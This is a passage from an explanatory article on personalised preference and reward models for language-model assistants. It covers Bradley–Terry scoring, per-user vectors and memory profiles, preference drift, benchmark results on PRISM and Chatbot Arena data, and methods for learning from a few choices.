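# Preference models that learn from one person: overfitting, drift and whose preferences to follow

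## What is a preference model for one person, and how does it keep updating?

A preference model is a program that predicts which of two things a person would rather have. For chatbots and other assistants built on large language models, these are usually two answers to the same request. The model scores each answer, and a higher score means that people should like the answer more. Most of these models predict what people in general would prefer. A preference model for one person gives different scores depending on who is asking, and an updating one revises those scores as the person keeps using the system.

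### How people's choices become scores

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it on sample answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions. Tone and tact are hard to teach with sample answers, because nobody can write down a single correct answer to imitate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the next stage of training uses comparisons.

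A comparison is a record of one person's choice between two answers to the same request. For example, a novelist pastes in a chapter and asks what is wrong with it. Answer A praises the dialogue and suggests that the middle might benefit from some tightening. Answer B says that the middle is dull and that four pages should be cut. She picks one, and the system records the request, the answer she chose and the one she rejected. Developers use many such records, from many people, to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict how much people will like it. They often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

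The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A choice of B changes these scores much more than a choice of A, because the model gave B a lower probability.

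The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can never reveal more than these differences. The novelist's choice of B is therefore evidence that she likes B better than A, but not that she likes either.

Once trained, the reward model scores the language model's answers in place of people, and developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model has faults and, without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that exploit them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly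 from the comparisons. Others leave the language model unchanged and steer its output as it answers, for example by drafting several answers and showing the one with the highest score.

### Adding the user to the score

The standard procedure discards the identity of the person who made each choice. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers merge everybody's choices, by majority vote or a similar rule, and fit one shared model that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a request x. The model's 0.73 could mean that everyone leans mildly towards gentle criticism, or that 73 people in 100 always want it and 27 never do. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, and in the second the shared model steers the assistant towards gentle answers for 27 people who dislike them.

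The fix is to add the user as an input to the score, which becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user. The rest of the formula stays the same. The model can now score B above A for the novelist and A above B for her neighbour. Building such a per-user model in practice means deciding what u contains and where the system stores it.

One option is to give each person separate weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model for each user on that user's comparisons alone, starting each time from a language model with seven billion parameters. In theory, this should fit best if there is enough data from the person. But Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that training-based personalisation needs a lot of data per person, usually where data is scarce, and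 far more computing than the alternatives.

An arrangement that needs fewer resources keeps one set of weights for everybody and stores a short vector, a list of numbers, for each person. The shared part of the model takes in the request, the answer and the person's vector, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. The system can learn the vector alongside the shared weights, or a second network can compute it from a handful of the person's comparisons. Either way, the novelist cannot look at her vector and tell which number represents bluntness.

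She can do that with a written profile, or memory, which is a few lines of ordinary text such as "writes literary fiction; wants harsh notes". The system gives the language model this text with her request. It may never compute a score, since the text alone is enough to change the answer. This is a looser kind of preference model, but it serves the same purpose because the same request gets different answers for different people.

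The remaining option is to put the person's past choices in the prompt. Dong and colleagues tested a system that searched the user's recorded comparisons for the three whose requests most resembled the new one, added them to the prompt as examples, and had a language model predict the user's choice from them. Nothing needs retraining, so a new choice can affect predictions immediately. The search is the weak point. Ziems and colleagues warn that a simple search engine may match on shared words and miss what the user needs, and that a new user has few past choices to search. This shortage of data, called the cold start problem, affects every form of per-user model to some degree.

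### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the novelist pastes in a chapter on her first day. The system knows almost nothing about her, so its answer comes mostly from the shared model and is gentle. She reacts, and the system records her reaction and updates what it stores about her. If it keeps separate weights for her, a small training step makes similar answers less likely if she disliked this one. If it keeps a vector, the vector shifts slightly. If it keeps a written profile or a store of past choices, it adds a line or an entry. The updated model responds to her next chapter, and she reacts again.

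This last step separates an updating model from one trained once on a fixed dataset, because the system's predictions now determine which evidence it collects. If it settles on blunt notes and shows her nothing else, it stops collecting comparisons between blunt and gentle notes, and a later change in her taste is less likely to show up in the record.

Her reaction can provide explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is anything she means as a verdict, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a correction ("stop softening it"). Implicit feedback is what the system infers from behaviour that had some other purpose, such as rewording the request, staying to talk for another half hour, or leaving. Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes her no effort, but it is much harder to interpret. If she closes the window after a page of harsh notes, she may have gone off to cut the four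 pages or she may be upset, and the log is the same in both cases.

Ziems and colleagues connect this to an old distinction in economics between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want). Their example is a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that learns from this behaviour will give direct answers, although hints might better serve the student's own aim of learning the subject.

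In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) update a language model's weights after each message from the user, without anyone rating the answers. When the user replies to an answer, the same model recomputes the probability of each token in that answer, given both the original request and the reply. The update penalizes tokens that became less probable and boosts those that became more probable. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a sentence and complains, and the penalty falls on the extra words. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the adjustments are close to zero. The paper classifies all these messages as implicit feedback because nobody asked the user for a label, though a complaint like the one in the example is an explicit correction.

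The method learned fast for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. The updated model's answers beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. However, another language model played the user, and a language model also judged the comparisons. A simulated user has one clear taste and complains reliably when an answer doesn't fit it, while the novelist will sometimes close the window without giving any feedback.

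### Three ways the picture can change

If the novelist's profile changes from "wants blunt criticism" in January to "prefers encouragement" by August, the change could have quite different causes.

She may have joined a writing group that criticizes her drafts every week, and now she wants encouragement from the assistant to keep writing. This is preference change, a real change in what the person wants, whatever its cause.

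Alternatively, her preferences may not have changed since January. Over the summer she has been pasting in her ten-year-old's school stories and asking for something kind to say about them, and the system now treats kindness as one of her own preferences. This is estimate drift, a change in the system's picture of a person that no change in the person explains. Google has reported errors that could produce it. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper on the personalisation of Google's assistant Gemini, describes a user who buys concert tickets as a present for a brother and then gets suggestions for heavy metal shows. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a parent whose hundreds of photos from a golf course suggest a love of golf, when the parent is there for a son.

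In the third history, the assistant's answers became gentler over the months, perhaps because the shared model underneath favours gentle answers. She got used to them, and blunt notes now sting in a way they did not before. This is induced change, a preference change caused by the system itself.

Asking her would expose the drift, since she would say that she never wanted encouragement. It would help much less in telling whether the writing group or the assistant changed her preference, because in both cases she really does want gentler notes and may not know what changed her mind.

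The record can also go out of date when the person changes. Venkatachary mentions a suggested anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement about memory in ChatGPT, describes an assistant that keeps recommending takeaways in Singapore after the user has flown home. OpenAI's remedy is to rewrite memories as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. This works well for facts with a date attached, but the system can't use a date to work out when a writer has had enough of bluntness.

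### What deployed assistants are known to do

According to their makers, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all personalise through text. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what can shape a reply: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files, and connected apps such as Gmail. When saved memories arrived in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also composed memory from many past chats without being told to, and in 2026 the company rebuilt the whole memory system around it. The system is meant to apply even unstated preferences, such as a taste for local options in someone who has mentioned living near San Francisco.

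Claude saves its memory as separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The user can open, edit or delete each topic and ask Claude to search earlier conversations. Gemini uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights". If users opt in, it also retrieves material from Gmail, Photos and other Google services. One person's mail and photos can be orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens Gemini 3 can take in at once, so the system selects and condenses what seems relevant, which Venkatachary calls context packing. In November 2026 Google was rolling out a memory summary that users can edit. Keverenge (2026) found in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the summary was sorted into background, work, relationships,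 interests and preferences, and included a history of changes.

Of the four forms, these assistants use the written profile and something similar to past choices in the prompt. They mostly retrieve conversations, mail and files, rather than pairs of answers with the preferred one marked.

Ratings seem to affect the general model rather than the text about one user. Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account and uses it to improve its products and models generally. Woodward asks users to give a thumbs-down when Gemini over-personalises, but to correct a wrong belief by saying so in the chat ("I don't like golf"). OpenAI may likewise use chats and remembered details from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. One person's reactions can therefore quickly edit the text about that person and also, more slowly, change the model's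 weights for everybody.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't fully disclose how their assistants store what they learn about a user. Text is the best guess for all three, because the help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic mention no per-user weights or vectors and Google's technical paper describes retrieval, but they may also use something else. The companies also don't publish the rules for when a passing remark is saved to memory, or how heavily a saved remark weighs against the current request. Users can see only part of the record. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary can leave things out, and that the list of sources beneath a reply may not show every factor that shaped it.

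## What is gained by learning each person's preferences separately?

A shared model can't satisfy everyone when people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. A system that doesn't distinguish between users can always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. Or it can choose at random in proportion to those preferences, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Training the shared model better wouldn't help, because its figure of 51% is already correct and it has no information about who is asking.

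### How much there is to gain

Barreto and colleagues turn the example into a game. A player picks one of the two answers, a user arrives at random, and the player wins if that user prefers the chosen answer. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first answer, and let E stand for the average over all users. A player who has to pick before seeing the user does best by always choosing the more popular answer, and wins with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A player who sees the user first can choose whatever that user is more likely to prefer, and wins with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The informed player never does worse:

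E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

Choosing the best answer for each person satisfies people at least as well, on average, as giving everyone the one answer that is best on average.

How much better the informed player does depends on how people disagree. In the earlier example, gentle criticism was chosen 73 times in 100. If each person chooses it 73% of the time, both players win 73% of the time, so knowing the user adds nothing. If 73 people always want it and 27 never do, the informed player wins every time and the uninformed one still wins 73% of the time. All of the gain comes from people who lean against the majority, so the two sides of the inequality are equal whenever everyone leans the same way, however strongly.

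The inequality also assumes that the system knows each user's z. A real system has to estimate z from a few choices and will sometimes put the novelist in the wrong camp. Suppose a per-user model correctly places 80% of the people in each camp. On a question that splits people 51 to 49, it gives 80% of them the answer they prefer, compared with 51% for the shared model. On a question that splits them 90 to 10, the per-user model still satisfies 80%, but the shared model satisfies 90%. The minority is much better off with the per-user model, and the majority is worse off. A system can reduce the majority's loss by giving the majority's answer unless it has good evidence about the person.

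Learning each person's preferences separately can also make training harder. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on a trained model's error and compare models that take the user as an input with models that don't. When all users agree, the user input cannot improve the best achievable predictions, and it generally loosens the bound, so the model may need more examples to become equally accurate.

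### The average user

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that merging everybody's choices trains a model for an "average user" who may match no real person, and suppresses minorities. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, the trained model will favour directness.

The scoring formula helps to explain how the preference of a 40% minority can vanish from the output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of only about 0.4 between the two scores. But a system that drafts several answers and shows the highest-scoring one will always show the direct answer that the majority prefers. Reinforcement learning also favors the direct answer, although its penalty for departing from the original model limits this effect somewhat.

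Gârbacea adds that the problem compounds, because someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If 60% of people side with the majority on each of three unrelated questions, only about 22% side with it on all three. With ten questions, fewer than one person in a hundred does. Real tastes tend to be correlated, so the true shares would be higher, but it doesn't take many questions before most people are in the minority on at least one.

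She also appeals to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns rankings of separate options, while reward models fit continuous scores to probabilistic choices. She uses it by analogy to support the weaker claim that every way of merging conflicting preferences involves a value judgement. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that per-user models work better in practice.

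Her boldest claim is that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it serves people with unusual preferences better and nobody worse. This would follow from the inequality if systems knew what each user wanted, but it needs testing for systems that have to guess.

### Real people and simulated ones

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, like the one who liked concise and casual summaries in the experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues. Barreto and colleagues built simulated users from 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each user either liked or disliked each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons from a new user, their per-user model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same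 ten comparisons in the prompt.

In a further test, existing reward models stood in for users. The researchers kept only the examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority, and the per-user model then matched or beat the shared one in most cases. Both experiments are good evidence that the method can find differences between users when they exist, but they don't measure how much real people differ. Few people choose answers by the number of adverbs, as simulated users did in the first experiment.

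Data on real people's choices come mainly from two collections. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, including representative samples of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then rated answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The researchers steered them towards values and controversial issues, where they expected people to disagree. The other collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

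Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, turned the Chatbot Arena and PRISM data into a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench. They kept people with at least five comparisons, requests that a language model rated as open to personalisation, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed. This left 131 of the 13,383 people in Chatbot Arena, with a median of seven comparisons each, and about 720 people from PRISM, with a median of 22. The PRISM median overstates how much separate evidence there is about each person, because participants rated several answers at a time and the researchers turned those ratings into pairs. One round of four answers can produce six comparisons on a single request.

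Because the benchmark was filtered to keep requests on which taste should matter most, a gain measured there is probably larger than the gain on everything people ask a chatbot.

### Predicting what people choose

SynthesizeMe, a method proposed by Ryan and colleagues, writes a description of the user from their past choices. A language model first guesses the reasons for those choices. The system keeps the guesses that help predict the person's other choices, summarises them as a short persona, and selects a few informative past choices. The persona and these choices go into the prompt of an AI judge, which predicts which of two new answers the person will prefer.

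In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for this kind of prediction. It reads three of the user's past comparisons, infers what the user probably wants from the current request, writes weighted criteria and scores both answers against them. The criteria change with the request, so the same user can get one set for music recommendations and another for a discussion of moral responsibility. The system can also repeat the scoring 16 times, add eight scorings based on similar users, and combine the results.

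The table gives the share of choices that each system predicted correctly. Guessing would get 50%. The SynthesizeMe figures are for the best variant in each case, and P-GenRM is compared with a shared reward model of the same size.

| System | Dataset | Without the user's data | With the user's data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe, 70 billion parameters (Ryan and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena | 56.7% | 62.0% | 5.3 |
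| | PRISM | 54.4% | 57.8% | 3.4 |
| Trained reward model with SynthesizeMe, 70 billion (Ryan and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena | 71.5% | 72.2% | 0.7 |
| | PRISM | 63.5% | 64.0% | 0.5 |
| P-GenRM, 8 billion (Zhang and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 |
| | PRISM | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 |
| P-GenRM, 8 billion, repeated scoring (Zhang and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena | 67.2% | 75.9% | 8.7 |
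| | PRISM | 63.3% | 68.1% | 4.8 |
| P-GenRM, 70 billion (Zhang and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena | 71.1% | 73.4% | 2.3 |
| | PRISM | 63.4% | 66.2% | 2.8 |

SynthesizeMe clearly helps an AI judge that has had no training on such choices. But an ordinary shared reward model, trained on thousands of choices from the same two collections, does much better than that judge without using any personal information. Adding SynthesizeMe to the shared model changes the result by less than the margin of error, and it brought no improvement in three of the six configurations that Ryan and colleagues tried. They recommend training a shared model on this kind of data first, where it exists, and then personalising it.

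Most of SynthesizeMe's gain seems to come from the past choices in the prompt. With the largest judge, the persona alone did worse than no personal information, and the past choices alone did at least as well as both together. Demographic details didn't help that judge on PRISM either, where its accuracy was 53.9% with them and 54.4% without.

P-GenRM is the stronger evidence, since it beats a trained shared model. But it also reasons in writing before it scores and went through several extra stages of training, either of which might help without any personal data. Two further results suggest that the personal data matters. When the system scored answers using only the preferences of similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the shared model on both. On Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose from 59.8% with one past comparison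 to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, then levelled off. With only one or two comparisons, the shared model was more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' results also bear on Gârbacea's claim about minorities. They sorted the PRISM data into 50 groups with similar preferences, some with 18 examples and some with hundreds, and averaged the accuracy over groups so that small ones counted as much as large ones. By this measure, the large shared model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, while the 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM stayed at about 65%. So the shared model serves small groups worse, by a few points, and P-GenRM mostly avoids this. However, the groups are based on the system's own descriptions of people's preferences, so they aren't minorities in the everyday sense, such as national or religious ones.

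### What the 76% ceiling measures

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 75.94%. The model had no information about the user, so this score does not establish a limit on personalised prediction.

The benchmark contains 2,830 questions that real people asked online, one per person, each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. The lists come from the longer explanations people wrote with their questions. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it, and the task is to pick the one that followed it. The lists therefore reflect real needs, but the people who asked the questions never chose between the answers.

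A model without the list can still do better than chance, because some personal wishes are also common sense. For example, one person with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most readers would expect from a good answer. The answers that ignored the list were also somewhat worse in general. Human annotators rated their helpfulness between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the others. When Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash the list, its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, to between 98% and 99%, which shows how much personalisation could improve accuracy on this test.

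Filling that gap from a person's history is harder. Pasting ten of the user's earlier posts into the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. When a separate model first used the posts to guess what the person wanted from a particular answer, accuracy recovered and often passed its original level. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a description of the user, and tested them on three subject areas. The description improved 12 of 15 results for models built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, but only 5 of 15 for models built on a smaller one, which had mostly done better without the description.

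### Better predictions and unchanged answers

These figures all measure how well models predict preferences. Users benefit only if the assistant then writes better answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better prediction leads to better answers.

The researchers regard training a separate language model for each user as too expensive, so they left the language model unchanged and steered it with a per-user reward model. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each token's log-probability, and writes the token with the highest total. They then measured how well the reward model and the combined system each ranked the same pairs of answers and, on one dataset, how closely the combined system's text resembled what the person had written.

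On PRISM, with a single test choice for each of 139 new users, the shared reward model ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly and the per-user models ranked between 52.8% and 74.3% correctly. On all the test choices the gap was smaller, with the shared model at 64.5% and the best per-user model at 62.7%. Ryan and colleagues also found that none of three earlier kinds of per-user model beat a shared model on their filtered version of PRISM. P-GenRM appeared later, so Rezk and colleagues didn't test it.

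A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs was also a poor predictor of the accuracy of the system it steered. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between reward model accuracy and steered system accuracy was 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM and 0.08 to 0.31 on TLDR, a dataset of summaries.

The test of real writing used researchers' abstracts and the titles that the same researchers gave their papers. Each system wrote a title, which was scored by its word overlap with the real one. LoRE is a per-user method that describes each person as a mixture of shared reward functions. With a language model of seven billion parameters, LoRE and a shared reward model both led to an overlap score of 46.0, although LoRE ranked only 65.6% of pairs correctly and the shared model ranked 85.0%. The score without any reward model was 45.5.

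A simpler kind of personalisation did improve the titles. The score rose to 48.9 when the prompt included examples of the person's own earlier choices, selected for their similarity to the new abstract. The examples helped language models with three and seven billion parameters, but slightly lowered the score of a model with half a billion. No test used examples from a different researcher, so part of the improvement may come from seeing what titles in that field look like.

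Rezk and colleagues also show how an earlier testing method could have hidden the problem. When the shared reward model scored the titles it had helped generate, it rated them above the unsteered ones in 99.9% of cases, although their overlap with the real titles was only half a point higher.

TLDR is the exception to these negative results. Its users differ in simple, either-or style preferences, and each new user supplied 100 comparisons. LoRE ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly, against 73.7% for the shared model, and it also did better when used to steer a language model. Per-user reward models can therefore work well when the differences are simple and there is plenty of data.

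The negative results may not apply to methods that train the language model directly. Steering word by word requires the reward model to score unfinished sentences, which is a known source of error. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model directly, with P-GenRM as the reward model, and its average mark for personalised quality rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. But AI judges gave the marks, and the study didn't include a language model trained on a shared reward model for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from personalisation.

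### Who benefits, and on which tasks

The evidence that learning each person's preferences separately helps is strongest for predicting choices between chatbot answers on matters of taste and values, for people who have made at least three comparisons. The gain over a good shared model is roughly two to five points, or five to nine with repeated scoring, and it depends heavily on one method. People with less common preferences probably gain more. On present evidence, a shared model is safer for someone who has made only one or two comparisons. Learning preferences separately gains nothing on questions where everyone wants the same thing, such as whether a date is right.

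The best evidence that personalisation improves the answers themselves is for text that should sound like the user, where the gain came from putting the person's own examples in the prompt. Deployed assistants already do something similar with past chats. It is still unclear whether people are happier with a personalised assistant, because none of these studies had the same people try an assistant with and without personalisation and say which they preferred.

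The studies also provide little evidence about long-term use. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison, up to the 15 they tested. They point out that companies could learn from hundreds of conversations with each person, but academic researchers lacked real data on that scale. Most published methods therefore have to work with a couple of dozen choices or fewer.

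## How can a model learn one person's preferences from a few choices?

Suppose that past users of a writing assistant chose the shorter of two answers 60% of the time. The novelist is new, and she picks the shorter answer in one of her first five choices. Her own record suggests that she wants short answers 20% of the time, while past users' records suggest 60%.

Pooling uses other people's data to steady the estimate for one person. A simple way is to start her record with imaginary choices that match the average. If the system gives the average the weight of ten choices, she starts with six short and four long. Adding her five real choices, one of them short, makes 7 short out of 15, or 47%. If she reaches fifty real choices and ten are short, the pooled figure becomes 16 out of 60, or 27%. Statisticians call the starting assumption a prior, and it matters less as her own choices accumulate.

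The system should draw only cautious conclusions from five choices. An average user, who prefers the short answer 60% of the time, has about a 9% chance of picking it at most once in five. Among a million such users, a system that relied on the raw figures would misclassify about 87,000 as preferring long answers.

### When a personal estimate helps

A personal estimate helps only when its error is smaller than the person's distance from the average. If someone's true rate is p, the rate in a record of n choices typically misses it by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the novelist's true rate is 50%. The rate from five choices misses it by about 22 points, while the average misses it by only 10, so the system should use the average until it has about 25 of her choices. If her true rate is 20%, the average misses it by 40 points and the rate from five choices by about 18, so the system should start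 using her record almost at once.

Pooling is a compromise between a user's own record and the average across users, and it gives worse estimates for people with unusual tastes. For a user whose true rate is 20%, the pooled estimate after five choices is 47% on average, which is 27 points too high and less accurate than her own record. For a user whose true rate is 60%, the record misses by 22 points and the pooled estimate by only about 7.

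The system can't tell in advance which kind of user it has, so the right weight for the prior depends on how much people differ. A weight of ten suits a population whose true rates typically lie about 15 points from 60%. If they typically lie about 28 points away, the right weight is about two, and the system then estimates a rate of 31% for a user who chose the short answer once in five choices. A system can estimate this spread from its past users.

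### Too many questions for too few choices

Real preferences are harder to learn than a single rate. Answers differ in tone, structure and content as well as length, and a comparison gives no more information than a yes-or-no answer. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who differ only in 13 likes and dislikes. Telling all of these users apart would take at least 13 choices, even with perfectly chosen comparisons and no mistakes. Real people have more complicated tastes, make mistakes and often leave fewer than 13 comparisons, while a reward model may have billions of weights to adjust.

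A few choices give a model little data about a person, which is called the sparsity problem. Nearly every solution pools data from many people. The methods differ in how much they learn from everyone and how much they learn from the new person's own choices.

A separate model for each user has the most to learn from that person's choices. It can represent any taste, including one that nobody else has, but few people will ever supply enough comparisons to train it. Training a reward model usually requires thousands, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025).

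### A position for each person

A learned user vector pools much more information across users. Each user in the training data starts with a random vector. Training then adjusts the shared network to fit everyone's choices and each vector to fit that user's choices, so people who choose alike tend to end up with similar vectors. A new user has no vector, so the system freezes the network and searches for the vector that best explains her first choices.

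Barreto and colleagues tried a version of this approach in which several layers of a neural network helped turn features into scores. It predicted poorly after ten comparisons from a new user, probably because ten were too few to set all the numbers specific to that user. The PAL method makes the job easier by describing each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. The mixture places the person in the same space as the answers, and answers closer to the person score higher.

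In variational preference learning (VPL), a second network, the encoder, reads a new user's comparisons and outputs a vector directly, without a search. During training, the encoder outputs a range of plausible vectors, and the system draws one at random before scoring the answers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this noise pushes the scoring network to give sensible scores for vectors that belong to nobody in the training data, which should help with new users. Because the encoder has already learned from everyone in the training data how choices reveal tastes, it needs no further training for a new user.

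The encoder's weakness is that it can learn to produce much the same vector for everyone. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's vectors barely changed as new users supplied more comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a judge preferred VPL's personalised answers to ordinary ones 78% of the time after five choices, and 80% of the time after both ten and twenty.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep the encoder but make it track its own uncertainty. Their method, VRF, turns each comparison into an estimate μᵢ of the person's position with a variance σᵢ², and combines the estimates like this:

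μ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), σ² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

Suppose one comparison puts the novelist at 2 on a scale, with a variance of 1, and a vaguer one puts her at 0, with a variance of 4. The combined estimate is 1.6, closer to the clearer comparison, and its variance is 0.8, lower than either comparison's. VRF then compares her position and uncertainty with a small set of typical preferences learned from all users, and mixes their scores, giving more weight to the preferences closest to hers. When those scores differ on a pair of answers, it moves its prediction towards 50%. In one of the paper's examples, a user with three consistent comparisons gets a much wider distribution than a user with nineteen.

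### Shared features, personal weights

Three groups arrived at nearly the same simpler design in 2025. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model, Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF. In each, the score is a weighted sum:

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) lists the features of answer y to request x, which are the same for everybody, and w_u lists the weights user u gives those features. Suppose there are two features, bluntness and brevity. The gentle answer to the novelist's chapter has features (0.2, 0.5) and the blunt one has (0.9, 0.6), so the blunt answer is 0.7 higher on bluntness and 0.1 higher on brevity. If the novelist's weights are 2 and −1, the blunt answer's score is higher by 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 79% chance that she picks it. A neighbour with weights of −2 and 1 would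 pick it 21% of the time.

The system learns in two stages. First, it uses the choices of many people, labelled by who made them, to learn the features and everyone's weights together. Then it freezes the features and fits only the new user's weights. This second stage is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the search can't get stuck on weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. The novelist's choices only have to determine two weights, or perhaps thirty, because other people's choices have already determined the features.

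Nobody has to name the features in advance. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the features that PReF had learned from simulated users, its descriptions included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, close to the traits they had given those users. But the training data must record who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting personal weights to the features inside an ordinary shared model, and the result was no better than the shared model itself. Apparently, a model trained without data on who chose what doesn't learn the features on which people disagree.

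More features can describe finer differences between people, but they also require the model to estimate more weights for each new user. With far too many, the design amounts to a separate model for each person. The best number varies a lot between studies. Barreto and colleagues got their most reliable results with at least 32 features, while PReF gained little beyond six when each user supplied 40 choices.

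The designs also make different assumptions about a new user. PReF adds a penalty on large weights, (β/2)‖w‖², which keeps a few odd choices from producing extreme weights. With no data, it sets every weight to zero and gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. PReF therefore starts from no preference, whereas the pooled estimate in the opening example started from the average preference. LoRe requires weights that are never negative and add up to one, so it can represent a user who ignores a feature but not one who dislikes it. If some people hate bluntness, LoRe needs another feature that rewards gentleness.

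Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mainly on simulated users. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits such as a taste for long answers. In the other, language models supplied extra judgements on behalf of PRISM participants, because PReF learns best when many people judge the same pair of answers and the original data has no such overlap. With fewer than ten choices from a new user, PReF beat a shared model by 10 to 15% on a measure of how well it ranked preferred answers above rejected ones. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data from that person to perform as well as PReF.

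A small trial also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices for PReF to learn from, then 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them, without knowing that the second half was different. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. This is rare direct evidence that people like the adapted answers. However, nobody saw a version adapted to another volunteer, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would have liked.

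### Learning a good starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the features and weights but train the system to adapt. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses meta-learning, or learning how to learn. It looks for starting weights from which the system can learn most of any user's preferences from a few choices.

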